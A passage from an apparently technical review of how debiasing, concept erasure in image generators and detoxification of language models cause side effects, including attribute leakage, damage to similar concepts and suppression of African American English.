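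After training, combined accuracy on the two versions rose for every attribute in all three models. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three.

| Physical appearance questions | Ambiguous, before → after | With enough information, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
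| Llama | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

The researchers report p < 0.001 for each of the three declines. In Llama, accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell significantly for sexual orientation (5.6 points) and disability (4.0 points). But accuracy rose in 19 of the 27 comparisons on ambiguous questions outside the training target, counting transgender identity separately from gender.

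The sizes of the declines are less certain for Mistral and Qwen. The percentages include only answers in the required format, which Mistral often failed to use before training. Counting its invalid answers as wrong would reduce its decline on physical appearance from 11.0 points to about 7.6. Qwen's decline amounts to 19 of 788 questions, and its results include an impossible p-value of 1.611, so its significance figures need checking. Llama answered all the ambiguous appearance questions in the required format before and after training, so invalid answers do not explain its 14.3-point decline.

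A larger problem is that accuracy does not measure stereotyping. Every wrong answer to an ambiguous question names a person, but that choice may match the stereotype or contradict it. If the extra errors were split evenly between the two, the model would be more willing to guess but no more prejudiced. The results for physical appearance fit this explanation, because the models did worse when they should have withheld judgement and better when they should have chosen someone. On gender questions, they improved on both versions or were already almost perfect, as might be expected after training on such questions.

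### Separating the possible causes

Substitution is an unlikely explanation for much of the StereoSet evidence because it requires learning, and three of the four techniques left the model's weights unchanged. Shared representations and general damage are more plausible causes of their spillover. The fourth technique, BiasEdit, changes the weights, but its training rewards equal probabilities for the two meaningful continuations and stable predictions elsewhere, so it does not reward adopting another stereotype. DPO on BBQ rewards correct answers and could in principle produce substitution, but Paraschou and colleagues did not test whether the models replaced gender with another cue.

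An experiment could separate these causes by removing one cue and then measuring how much the model relies on a second under different conditions. The table gives the simplest predictions.

| Condition | Substitution | Shared representations | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit without retraining | No change | Change depends on overlap | Performance falls broadly |
| Edit, then retrain on data where the cues are correlated | Reliance grows | Change may persist | Performance may recover |
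| Edit, then retrain on data where they are uncorrelated | Little change | Change may persist | Performance may recover |
| Random edit of the same size | No change | Little consistent change | Performance falls broadly |

The experimenters should vary the correlation only in the retraining data. If they also varied it in the original data, the network might learn different representations, and the first two explanations would again be hard to separate. They would also need to change only the second cue in the input and record how much the model's score changes. Alavi measured reliance this way, which distinguishes a cue that has gained weight from one whose weight is unchanged but no longer offset by another cue.

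The equivalent for language models is to change only the group a sentence mentions and score coherence separately. A control model trained for just as long on BBQ-style questions unrelated to social groups would show how much of the decline on physical appearance comes from learning to choose an answer.

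## Erasing concepts from image generators

Most direct measurements of spillover come from image generators, because researchers can give a model the same prompts before and after an edit and compare the pictures. Many of these tests include two methods from Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, ESD (2023) and UCE (2024). ESD retrains the model to steer its images away from the target concept. UCE solves an equation, instead of training, to make the model respond to the target's name as if it were another word.

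### Training away from the target

ESD (erased Stable Diffusion) needs no training pictures. It starts with two copies of the model and keeps one fixed. To erase Van Gogh's style, it repeats these steps:

1. The copy in training starts a picture for the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway.
2. The fixed copy predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it.
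3. The difference between the two predictions is the change that the prompt would make. ESD subtracts a multiple of it from the prediction without the prompt.
4. Training brings the edited copy's own prediction for the prompt closer to the result.

Let ε(x, c) be the fixed copy's prediction for an unfinished picture x with the prompt c, and ε(x) its prediction without a prompt. The edited copy learns to predict:

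ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The number η is the suppression strength. Correlated attributes enter through the bracket, which contains everything the model associates with the prompt. For "Van Gogh", that may include sunflowers and cypresses as well as thick brushstrokes.

Guidance, the procedure that pushes a picture towards its prompt, adds a multiple of the same difference. ESD therefore teaches the model to imitate guidance with a negative scale, which aims for the distribution:

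p(x) / p(c | x)^η, rescaled to add up to one

Suppose that, without a prompt, the model draws only the café pictures from the first section. At an early step, an unfinished picture already shows whether the person wears a leather jacket, but not whether they smoke. The chance of a cigarette is 40% with a jacket and 11.4% without one, so dividing by this chance favours people without jackets. The chance is 4% with a phone and 25.3% without one, so the division favours people with phones.

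| Invented shares of pictures | Leather jacket | Phone in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure, no prompt | 30% | 25% |
| Perfect removal of cigarettes | 22.5% | 30% |
| ESD, prompt "cigarette", η = 1 | 11% | 68% |
| ESD, prompt "cigarette", η = 2 | 3% | 93% |

Both attributes move in the same direction as under perfect removal, but much further. The calculation covers only one early step, so it shows the direction of the excess spillover but not its likely size. Users normally also apply guidance to the edited model, which multiplies the push. If editing has not changed the model's predictions without a prompt, η = 1 with a guidance scale of 2 has the same effect as η = 2 with a scale of 1.

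These shares apply only to prompts that name the target. Images from other prompts change because the model generates them with the same weights. One version of ESD edits only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends mainly on the words in the prompt. Another edits the remaining layers and can suppress nudity that the prompt does not mention, but it can also affect unrelated images in more ways.

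### Remapping the words of the prompt

UCE (unified concept editing) changes the matrices that convert each token's vector into a key and a value for cross-attention. Let W₀ be one of the original matrices, c the vector for the target's name, c* the vector for a replacement, and p₁, p₂ and so on the vectors for concepts to preserve. UCE chooses the new matrix W that minimises:

‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + ‖Wp₁ − W₀p₁‖² + ‖Wp₂ − W₀p₂‖² + …

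The first term gives the target the replacement's keys or values, and the others hold the preserved concepts in place. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = W₀ + (W₀c* − W₀c) cᵀ(ccᵀ + P)⁻¹, where P = p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + …

In practice, P also includes a small multiple of the identity matrix so that the inverse exists. For any other word, with vector q, the edit changes the output by:

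(W₀c* − W₀c) × g, where g = cᵀ(ccᵀ + P)⁻¹q

Every word therefore moves parallel to the line from the target to the replacement, and g determines how far and in which direction. Suppose UCE replaces "cat" with "animal" and preserves nothing, and all the vectors have length 1. Then g is approximately the cosine between q and c. If g is 0.6 for "tiger", then "tiger" moves 60% as far as "cat" did. It loses some of what distinguishes cats from animals in general and gains some of what distinguishes "animal" from "cat". Adding "tiger" to the preserved concepts reduces its g to almost zero, but unlisted neighbours can still move.

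The replacement varies with the target and the method. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) followed UCE's original settings, replacing Van Gogh with "art style", the Converse logo with "logo" and sexual content with an empty prompt. MACE, a related method, replaced objects with "sky".

### Attributes that move to another object

Attribute leakage shows the clearest increase after erasure. Saha and colleagues measured it as part of SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), a benchmark of 5,056 prompts covering 79 everyday objects, each with 64 combinations of size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". To test for leakage, they used the template "an image of a/an [attribute] [erased object] and a/an [kept object]". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to classify which objects had the attribute.

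| Method | Erased object has the attribute | Kept object has the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 31.6% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 24.4% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 29.3% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 33.0% | 61.1% |

The rate for the kept object rose by 17 to 26 percentage points. Three models that answer questions about pictures gave similar results. Tests of four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 gave almost the same figures.

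Across those four methods, the rate at which attributes appeared on the kept object rose by an average of 28 points for colours, 21 for materials and 16 for sizes. Size had the highest rate after erasure mainly because it started at 55%, compared with 20% for colour, although Saha and colleagues describe it as the attribute that leaks most.

The attention shift in the earlier example of the wooden bench and the bird can also occur when erasure fails. After an attempt to erase "couch", the model still drew the couch, but the attention weights for "large" moved from the couch to a donut. The attention maps for the target concepts stayed concentrated when erasure succeeded and spread over irrelevant parts of the picture when the target still appeared.

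Cross-attention may explain the amplification, because the weights of all the words at each location add up to one. Suppose the weights at one location are 0.5 for "bench", 0.2 each for "wooden" and "bird", and 0.1 for the rest. If erasure reduces the weight of "bench" to zero, the other weights double, so "wooden" and "bird" rise to 0.4 each. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their maps show only that attention and appearance changed together.

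### Whether the missing object explains the leak

A wooden bird could also appear because the picture no longer contains a bench. The prompt still specifies something wooden, and the bird is the only object left.

This could produce the whole increase, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose the kept object has the attribute in 70% of pictures without the other object and in 32% of pictures with it, both before and after the edit. If the original model omits the other object in 8% of pictures, the attribute's overall rate is 0.08 × 70% + 0.92 × 32%, or 35%. If the edited model omits it in 72% of pictures, the overall rate rises to 59%, even though the edit has changed only how often the other object appears.

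If that were the only cause, methods that remove the object more often should cause more leakage, but the SEE results do not show this pattern. RECE removed the object most often but caused less leakage than every method except UCE, while SPM removed it least often and caused the most leakage. However, the differences are small, and the results cover only six methods.

The couch example is stronger evidence that the missing object is not the only cause. After UCE erased "couch", CLIP found a large couch in 64.6% of the pictures and a large donut in 74.1%. These add up to 138.7%, so at least 38.7% of the pictures contained both. Before erasure, CLIP found a large donut in only 32.0% of the pictures, so at most 32.0% contained both. After erasure with SPM, at least 49.1% did. The donut therefore became large more often even in pictures that still had a large couch.

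This argument assumes that both percentages refer to the same pictures and that CLIP can recognise a large donut. Size is hard to judge because it depends on the object's surroundings and its distance from the viewer. A colour or material would be a better test.

The original model also sometimes omits an object, so those pictures can serve as a control. Researchers could compare how often the kept object shows the leaked attribute in those pictures and in the edited model's pictures that lack the target. Equal rates would suggest that the target's absence explains the leak, and a higher rate in the edited model would point to the edit. Another control would give both models a prompt such as "something wooden and a bird", which includes an attribute without naming the object it describes. Saha and colleagues report neither comparison.

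### Gender and ethnicity

Erasing a concept could also change how a model draws people by default. Wei and colleagues tested this with five methods in five domains: objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and logos. For gender, they used 15 sets of prompts in which only the word for the person changed. In one set, a person, a woman or a man walks down a street with an umbrella. Each prompt produced ten pictures, and the bias score was:

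B = average of [sim(neutral, man) − sim(neutral, woman)]

Here sim is the similarity that CLIP calculates between two pictures. If a "person" picture has a similarity of 0.80 to the "man" picture and 0.78 to the "woman" picture, it contributes 0.02 to the score. A positive score means the neutral pictures are closer to those of men. For ethnicity, the reference is "a White person", and the comparisons with Black and Asian people have separate scores.

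ESD raised the gender score in every domain:

| Concepts erased with ESD | Gender | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Objects | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Celebrities | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Art styles | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Unsafe content | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Logos | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.021 |

Three other methods on the same base model had mixed results. MACE raised the gender score in four domains, and UCE and CA each raised it in three. The fifth method, FMN, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and reduced its score from 0.009 to between −0.002 and 0.002. The score fell even in the object domain, where FMN failed to erase the targets, so the score can change without successful suppression.

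Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but none of their ethnicity scores for ESD is higher than the original model's. The supplement repeats the test with SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two pictures. On that measure, ESD's ethnicity scores are below the original model's in all five domains, and its gender scores range from 0.046 to 0.052, compared with 0.051 before erasure. These results do not support the ethnicity claim or the rise in gender bias, although SSIM is a weak test of gender because it responds to layout rather than meaning.

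The increase in the CLIP score is uncertain. All five comparisons use the same starting value of 0.005, so if that value was low by chance, every domain would appear to show an increase. Wei and colleagues give no margin of error. The score can also rise without any change in the neutral pictures, because the model could have changed how it draws women when the prompt asks for them. For example, if the neutral pictures' similarity to the pictures of men stays at 0.800 and their similarity to the pictures of women falls from 0.795 to 0.788, the score rises from 0.005 to 0.012. Counting the men and women in the neutral pictures would show whether the proportion of men had increased.

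ESD's gender score increased least after the erasure of unsafe content and most after the erasure of everyday objects. A correlation with the target would not predict this pattern either. Sexual images in training data may show women more often than men, so the score might be expected to change most for unsafe content. The unsafe category also includes violence, hate and other subjects, which could dilute an effect of sexual content. Still, general effects of fine-tuning fit these results better than a link between gender and the erased concepts. Wei and colleagues also note that methods with more training steps showed larger shifts in bias, which is consistent with this explanation.

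### Associations that weakened

Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, found that social associations mostly became weaker after erasure. They applied UCE and two other methods, SPARE and MUNBa, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used each method to erase 100 famous people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene, one at a time, which produced 900 edited models. They then used each model to generate images of all 100 members of the group that the erased concept came from.

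To measure an association, the team converted the pictures of each person into a vector with an image-recognition network. They then calculated the average similarity between people with one attribute and people with another, such as men and politicians. The change was:

ΔB = similarity before erasure − similarity after erasure

A positive value means a weaker association. Associations tended to weaken for all three methods and all three groups of concepts. Stereotypical combinations, such as male and politician, weakened most, and associations involving less famous people weakened more than those involving the most famous.

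Benitez Pereira and colleagues interpret this as a general loss of knowledge, including knowledge of stereotypes. The stereotypical pairs may have declined more simply because their associations started out stronger. If every similarity falls by a tenth, one of 0.60 drops by 0.06 and one of 0.30 by 0.03, but their ratio stays the same. Reporting relative changes would show whether stereotypes weakened more than other associations.

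These results do not directly contradict the gender scores from EMMA. EMMA compares an unspecified person with a man and a woman, while I-CARE compares pictures of named people. A model could draw male politicians who look less alike and still draw a man whenever the prompt contains "person". The I-CARE experiments on people also mistakenly used different random seeds before and after erasure, which added noise. The team does not claim its findings generalise to other datasets.

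### Damage to similar concepts

Erasing a concept often makes the model worse at drawing similar concepts. Amara, Humayun and colleagues tested this in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) with EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. They erased a concept such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted the model for others such as "tiger". They also tested artists with similar styles and pairs that people often name together, such as the sun and the moon. They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested concept.

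| Method | Target object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least damage, but it left the target recognisable in 41.8% of pictures. Every method did more damage to artists' styles than to objects. After Hieronymus Bosch's style was erased, for example, the models were poor at imitating Albrecht Altdorfer, another Renaissance painter.

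The pairs are the closest test of correlated concepts because their members often occur together. With all five methods, erasing one member of a pair also made the other rarer, which is joint suppression. But the test does not isolate the effect of co-occurrence, because the sun and the moon also look alike.

The size of the damage depends on the prompts. Wei and colleagues found that, with simple prompts, ESD reduced success on similar objects from 94.5% to 74.6% and on randomly chosen objects from 94.4% to 87.8%. SEE's prompts specify more detail, such as an object's size, colour and material together. On its prompts for concepts outside the target, success fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. When the target was "cup", success on "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47% under the four methods tested.

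Erasing one concept can stop a model from drawing a related object while leaving one of that object's attributes intact. After MACE, UCE and ESD were used to erase "apple", the models tended to respond to "orange" with orange-coloured pictures that lacked the features of the fruit. An evaluation that checked only colour would have missed this damage.

Erasing a concept usually does less damage to unrelated concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the effects were mostly limited to related concepts, but "bell cote" (a small bell tower) and "oboe" deteriorated whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. Concepts that a model has barely learned may therefore be fragile in general, and damage to them is poor evidence of a link to the erased concept.

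### How well similarity predicts the damage

Most benchmarks test only neighbouring concepts chosen in advance, so they miss damage to other concepts. I-CARE tests every concept in a group against every other. When SPARE erased a scene, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The result was weaker for people and dog breeds, and no measure of similarity predicted the damage reliably across all the groups and methods.

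Individual cases vary just as widely. When UCE erased the giant schnauzer, the four most damaged breeds were also the four most similar to it. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, were damaged more than the schnauzer itself.

Benitez Pereira and colleagues also checked whether concepts similar to the target improved. In 2.7% of cases, concepts more similar to the target improved more, by at least one of four measures. If the significance threshold was the usual 5%, chance alone would produce positive results at about this rate even with a single measure, so this is weak evidence of amplification.

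The retain set, the data used to protect other concepts, had a much clearer effect. SPARE erased "football field" three times, with different retain sets. The table gives the change in CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Scene | Standard retain set | Sports scenes only | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
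| Ocean | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Much of the damage to other sports scenes was therefore avoidable, despite their similarity to a football field. This result covers only one target and one method, but it limits what the entanglement bound can explain in practice.

Similar concepts can also gain properties from the replacement, as the UCE formula predicts. SPARE, which uses training instead of that formula, replaced an indoor ice rink with the moon, and some hockey arenas and ski slopes then looked like moons. When it replaced the tennis player Lleyton Hewitt with "kid", other athletes appeared as children or with childlike features. The researchers identified these cases by eye and did not count them. The properties that spread were tied to the replacement rather than to the original target.

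### Composition after nudity removal

Some methods that remove nudity also make a model worse at arranging ordinary objects. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 variants of erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, testing composition with prompts unrelated to nudity, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". Some edited models omitted one of the objects or gave it the wrong colour.

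The team also rewrote prompts that had produced nudity, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example. The table compares results on these neutral prompts with the average change across eight kinds of composition test.

| Method | Nudity removed | Composition score | Score on neutral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
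| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% |
| ADV | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, but it is a tendency among these methods rather than a necessary result of removing nudity. The worst composition results came from methods that removed all nudity. However, ACE and ResAlign-u removed all or nearly all of it with little or no average loss in composition. MACE removed less nudity than either and lost more in composition.

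ACE and ResAlign-u still did worse on the neutral versions of the nudity prompts, so their damage was concentrated near the target. EraseDiff failed almost everywhere, which indicates general damage. ADV's pictures could look realistic and still have the wrong contents. Its FID, a measure of overall realism, was 18.48, close to the original model's 17.87, but its composition score fell by more than a third.

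An average can also combine losses with gains. ESD's score for giving objects the right colour fell by 27%, while its score for shape rose by 9%. ACE's average was unchanged, but its score for placing objects correctly fell by 31% and its score for giving them the right texture rose by 9%.

The gains in shape may be an artefact. Eleven of the 17 variants scored higher than the original model, but every comparison uses the same original score, so if that score was unusually low, many variants would appear to improve. Even if the gains are real, they show that the models followed requests for shapes more accurately, not that any shape became more common.

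The colour results may be connected to attribute leakage. These prompts do not name the erased concept, so its absence cannot explain a colour on the wrong object. An ordinary object, such as a green banana, may still be missing, in which case the model cannot give it the requested colour. In a separate test, ESD's success rate at drawing two requested objects together fell from 35% to 24%.

### Which effects have good evidence, and in which models

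Damage to similar concepts is the best-supported effect, because several teams found it with different prompts and methods. It is also the only effect with evidence beyond the base models used in this section's other tests, which were Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, all released in 2022. Wang and colleagues found similar damage when they applied ESD to the newer SDXL and FLUX.

| Effect | Base models | Strength of the evidence |
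|---|---|---|
| Similar concepts become harder to draw | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, SDXL, FLUX | Strong, but only ESD on the last two |
| Requested attributes appear on another object | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 | Consistent increase, cause uncertain |
| Composition gets worse after nudity removal | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Strong for some methods, absent on average for others |
| Neutral pictures of people become closer to those of men | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Weak: small changes on one of two measures |
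| Social associations weaken | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Moderate for the direction, weak for stereotypes in particular |

There is much less evidence that erasing a concept amplifies correlated attributes than that it suppresses them along with the concept. Attribute leakage does increase an attribute, but the prompt asks for that attribute, which need not have any connection with the erased object in the training data. For example, erasing "bench" could lead a model to generate a wooden bird even if benches in the training data were not unusually likely to be wooden.

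The results may not carry over to newer generators. UCE edits separate matrices for the words of a prompt, whereas FLUX processes words and parts of the picture together, so the edit would need a different form. Even before editing, newer models also assign attributes to the right objects more often, which could make leakage rarer or just easier to detect.

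## Detoxifying language models and the loss of dialect

Developers detoxify a language model by trying to suppress insults, threats, slurs and similar language. The best-documented side effect is that this also suppresses African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. For example, "he be working" in AAE describes something he does regularly. The sentence is harmless, but detoxification may greatly reduce the probability a model gives such text. Standard American English, which some studies call white-aligned or white mainstream English, gains the share that AAE loses.

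### How a classifier learns to penalise dialect

Detoxification usually depends on text that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets and estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of 25,000 tweets, and of 0.35 with the label "abusive" in a collection of 100,000.

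The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. These rates are measured against the human labels, so if annotators marked some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true error rates for AAE are probably higher.

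Annotators may misjudge a dialect they don't know. To test this, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers, about three quarters of them white, whether tweets could offend anyone. When workers had no information about dialect, 42.5% of their answers for AAE tweets were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have answered more cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced, so unfamiliarity with AAE may explain only part of the difference.

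The choice of examples can also link harmless language to toxicity. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in toxic examples. This explains bias against mentions of minorities better than bias against dialect, because people who attack a group don't necessarily write in its dialect.

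For AAE, the search terms may matter more. The smaller collection of tweets started with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. Some Black speakers use former slurs harmlessly among themselves, so the search can pick up AAE tweets that outsiders then mislabel as offensive.

Commercial classifiers have shown the same bias. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and the African American English (AAE) equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

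### How decoding magnifies the bias

A program can use a toxicity classifier to change the probabilities of a language model's outputs:

p(x) × c(x)^ω, rescaled to add up to one

Here p(x) is the model's probability for a text x, c(x) is the classifier's probability that the text is harmless, and ω is the suppression strength. Suppose c(x) is 0.6 for harmless replies in AAE and 0.9 for harmless replies in standard English. Suppression then multiplies the odds of AAE relative to standard English by (0.6 / 0.9)^ω. The table assumes that 10% of the model's harmless replies were in AAE before suppression.

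| Strength ω | Relative odds of AAE multiplied by | AAE share | Standard English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 6.9% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 1.4% | 98.6% |

Ideal erasure would leave these shares unchanged, so the whole fall in AAE is excess spillover. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would correctly classify both kinds of reply as harmless, but the formula still turns the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 into a large penalty.

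Many methods apply such a penalty at every token instead of once to the finished text. Suppose a sentence has four places where the model can choose an AAE form or a standard one, and the classifier scores them 0.6 and 0.9 each time. At ω = 1, each penalty multiplies the odds of the fully AAE sentence relative to the fully standard one by 0.67, so all four multiply them by 0.20. At ω = 5, the four penalties multiply the odds by 0.0003, compared with 0.13 for a single penalty. Real penalties vary from token to token. They may also weaken later in the sentence, since the classifier may give both continuations a low score once the text contains AAE.

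### The experiments on GPT-2

Xu and colleagues measured this loss of dialect in GPT-2 medium, an early language model from OpenAI. They compared four methods of detoxification:

- DAPT continues the model's training on harmless comments.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations, then adjusts the activations during generation to lower the predicted toxicity.
- GeDi combines the model's probability for each token with probabilities from a smaller language model trained on the labelled data.
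- Filtering generates ten texts and returns the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

All four methods used labels from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless AAE tweets, on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Perplexity rose on all three sets, but more on the AAE tweets and identity mentions than on white-aligned English. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on identity mentions. Identity mentions are a topic rather than a dialect, so the clearest result for dialect comes from GeDi. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, this ratio rose to almost 400. GeDi's default strength of 30 made perplexity nearly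 infinite, so they used 0.3 in the main comparison.

They also gave the models the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned ones. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations usually became worse in other ways, especially after AAE prompts. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. However, if crowdworkers often misjudge AAE, their ratings of its fluency and style are also less reliable.

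The detoxification methods work differently, so a flaw in one of them cannot explain the results. But they share the same labelled data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of biased labels from the effects of other properties of that data. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the general rise in perplexity to the difference between online comments and tweets. If tweets in African American English differ from the comments more than white-aligned tweets do, training on any comments could widen the perplexity gap between the two groups of tweets. Repeating the experiment with corrected labels would test how much of the harm comes from labelling.

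### Filtering dialect out of the training data

Uneven false positives can also reduce the share of AAE in training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained other versions after removing pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left 22% of the pages.

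The filters raised the models' loss, the average negative log-probability per token, more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. Even without these filters, the loss was higher on AAE (5.53) than on white-aligned English (4.77), which makes perplexity about 2.1 times as high on AAE. Welbl and colleagues attribute this initial gap to the scarcity of AAE in C4, where it makes up only 0.07% of documents.

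C4's makers had already filtered it by dropping pages that contained words from a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs, which can also remove harmless uses of those words. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* cites earlier evidence that common language classifiers are more likely to misclassify AAE as non-English, so a filter that keeps only English pages could remove more AAE, regardless of toxicity.

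Filtering can harm a group even if the original model was no worse on text about that group. In the same experiments, the original model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans.

Loss can also miss severe bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on finished texts accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most:

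−(ln ε) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. A filter that rejected 99% of harmless AAE texts would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token AAE text by at most 0.046, even though the model would almost stop producing AAE. So a small increase in loss does not rule out bias, although a large increase is evidence of it.

Measuring toxicity has a similar problem. Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72% of AAE prompts with the original model and 22% with the most strictly filtered one. For white-aligned prompts, the figures were 59% and 14%. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects, both before and after filtering. A developer who relied on Perspective might therefore strengthen the suppression to remove a difference that people do not perceive.

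### Human feedback and covert stereotypes

Modern chatbots rely heavily on human feedback, which can suppress openly racist statements without changing how a model responds to dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models tweets in African American English and standard English, with prompts such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, so differences in content could not explain the results.

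Overt stereotypes are associations that appear when a prompt names a racial group, while covert stereotypes appear from dialect alone. The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans or speakers of African American English.

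| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.22 | 1.05 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 | No (p = 0.6) |

The gap widened because the overt stereotypes became more positive. Hofmann and colleagues also warn that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but in their direct comparison, the rise in the strength of covert associations from 0.153 to 0.187 was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The evidence therefore suggests that covert prejudice survived suppression, not that suppression amplified it. It also comes from a single pair of models, which may differ in other ways.

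The prejudice affected the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they associated with speakers. Across the models tested, the conviction rate in hypothetical trials was 68.7% when the defendant's statement was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Larger models predicted AAE better, as measured by perplexity, but showed more covert prejudice, so perplexity is a poor substitute for a test of stereotypes.

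### Dialect bias in reward models

Human feedback could also reduce the use of AAE through a reward model trained on people's preferences. Developers usually train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The distribution that maximises this objective resembles the formula for classifier-guided decoding:

p(x) × e^(r(x)/β), rescaled to add up to one

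Here r(x) is the reward, and a smaller β allows larger changes. If an AAE answer scores 0.2 lower than an equivalent standard answer and β is 0.05, the relative odds of AAE are multiplied by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a small, consistent bias in the reward could have a large effect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for such a bias. They took 1,843 prompts from a benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rules to convert the text to AAE. The reward models were on average four percentage points less accurate on the AAE versions, and the decline was significant for 12 of them. For example, one model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English. When the prompt and answers were in AAE, it favoured the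 answer that revealed the PIN.

All 17 reward models scored standard English answers higher than their translations into African American English (AAE), even when the prompt was in AAE. But for text that people had written, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE and two showed no significant preference. The models had to score these texts without a prompt, which is unusual for reward models.

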